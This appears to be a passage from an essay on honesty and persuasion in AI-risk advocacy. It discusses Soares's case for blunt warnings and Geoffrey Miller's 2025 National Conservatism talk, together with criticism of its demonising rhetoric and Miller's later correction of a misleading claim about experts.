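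There is little evidence that warning about AI danger without softening the message works. Soares reports in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that readers of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky were much more positive than he had expected, although they hadn't softened anything. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and Soares admits that the sample is filtered in some ways. Praise for the book also doesn't show that readers changed their minds, or that a milder book would have done worse.

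Plain honesty is also hard because nobody can say everything. One LessWrong member complained that campaigners talk readily about a halt to development but avoid the question of whose values an advanced AI should follow if somebody manages to control it. Outsiders notice the omission and suspect a sinister motive. The member thought the campaigners meant well and avoided the subject because it is hard to explain and easy to quarrel over. It is reasonable to leave a difficult subject out of a short speech, but changing the subject when someone asks about it is also a kind of selection, and an audience that came for the blunt truth will take it badly.

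In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told a conference of American nationalists in Washington that superhuman AI would be disastrous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he explains to other campaigners that he wanted to reach conservatives through the beliefs and values they already had. In the talk, he compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and described their makers as Bay Area atheists summoning a "sand god". *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* quotes a description of the talk as a call for "a literal holy war" on the people building AI.

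Choosing reasons that matter to an audience isn't wrong in itself. A doctor may tell a grandfather that quitting smoking will let him see his grandchildren grow up, and tell a runner that it will improve her times. Both reasons are true, and the doctor can accept both. One reader asked Miller whether he really opposed atheism and genetic enhancement, since pretending to would be manipulative. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. But he opposed contempt for religious people and the wish to replace humanity with machines. So he shared only some of the fears he had appealed to. He does better on openness, because he published the whole talk and explained why he gave it that way.

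Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong member, had hoped someone would look for common ground with conservatives, but thought Miller had mostly demonised people. A commenter added that liberals who heard AI described as a weapon against conservatives might decide they liked it. This is another example of Alexander's symmetry, with the added drawback that a speaker could win supporters for both sides with the same speech.

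Miller defended the hostility. He wanted the public to immediately stigmatise everyone associated with building superhuman AI, because elections and treaties would take too long. He described this as using people's instincts for moral judgment and ostracism, which makes it a clear case of persuasion without reasoning. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the first priority should be for people to understand the risks accurately, including which ones are real. He was happy for people to condemn those responsible for the most advanced systems, but he pointed out that "associated with" could also cover someone who works on self-driving cars or is trying to prevent what Miller feared. Miller called this reasonable and largely agreed.

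A more ordinary mistake in the talk shows why Habryka's priority matters. Miller told the conference that, generally, the more people know about AI, the more likely they think it is to destroy humanity. When a reader challenged this, he conceded that he should have said the more they know about AI *risks and safety*. People who know about those topics are a much narrower group, which worried people are more likely to join. The original claim sounded like evidence, and it would have persuaded exactly the listeners who were trying to defer to experts. He posted the correction in the comments on a forum that few of them are likely to read.
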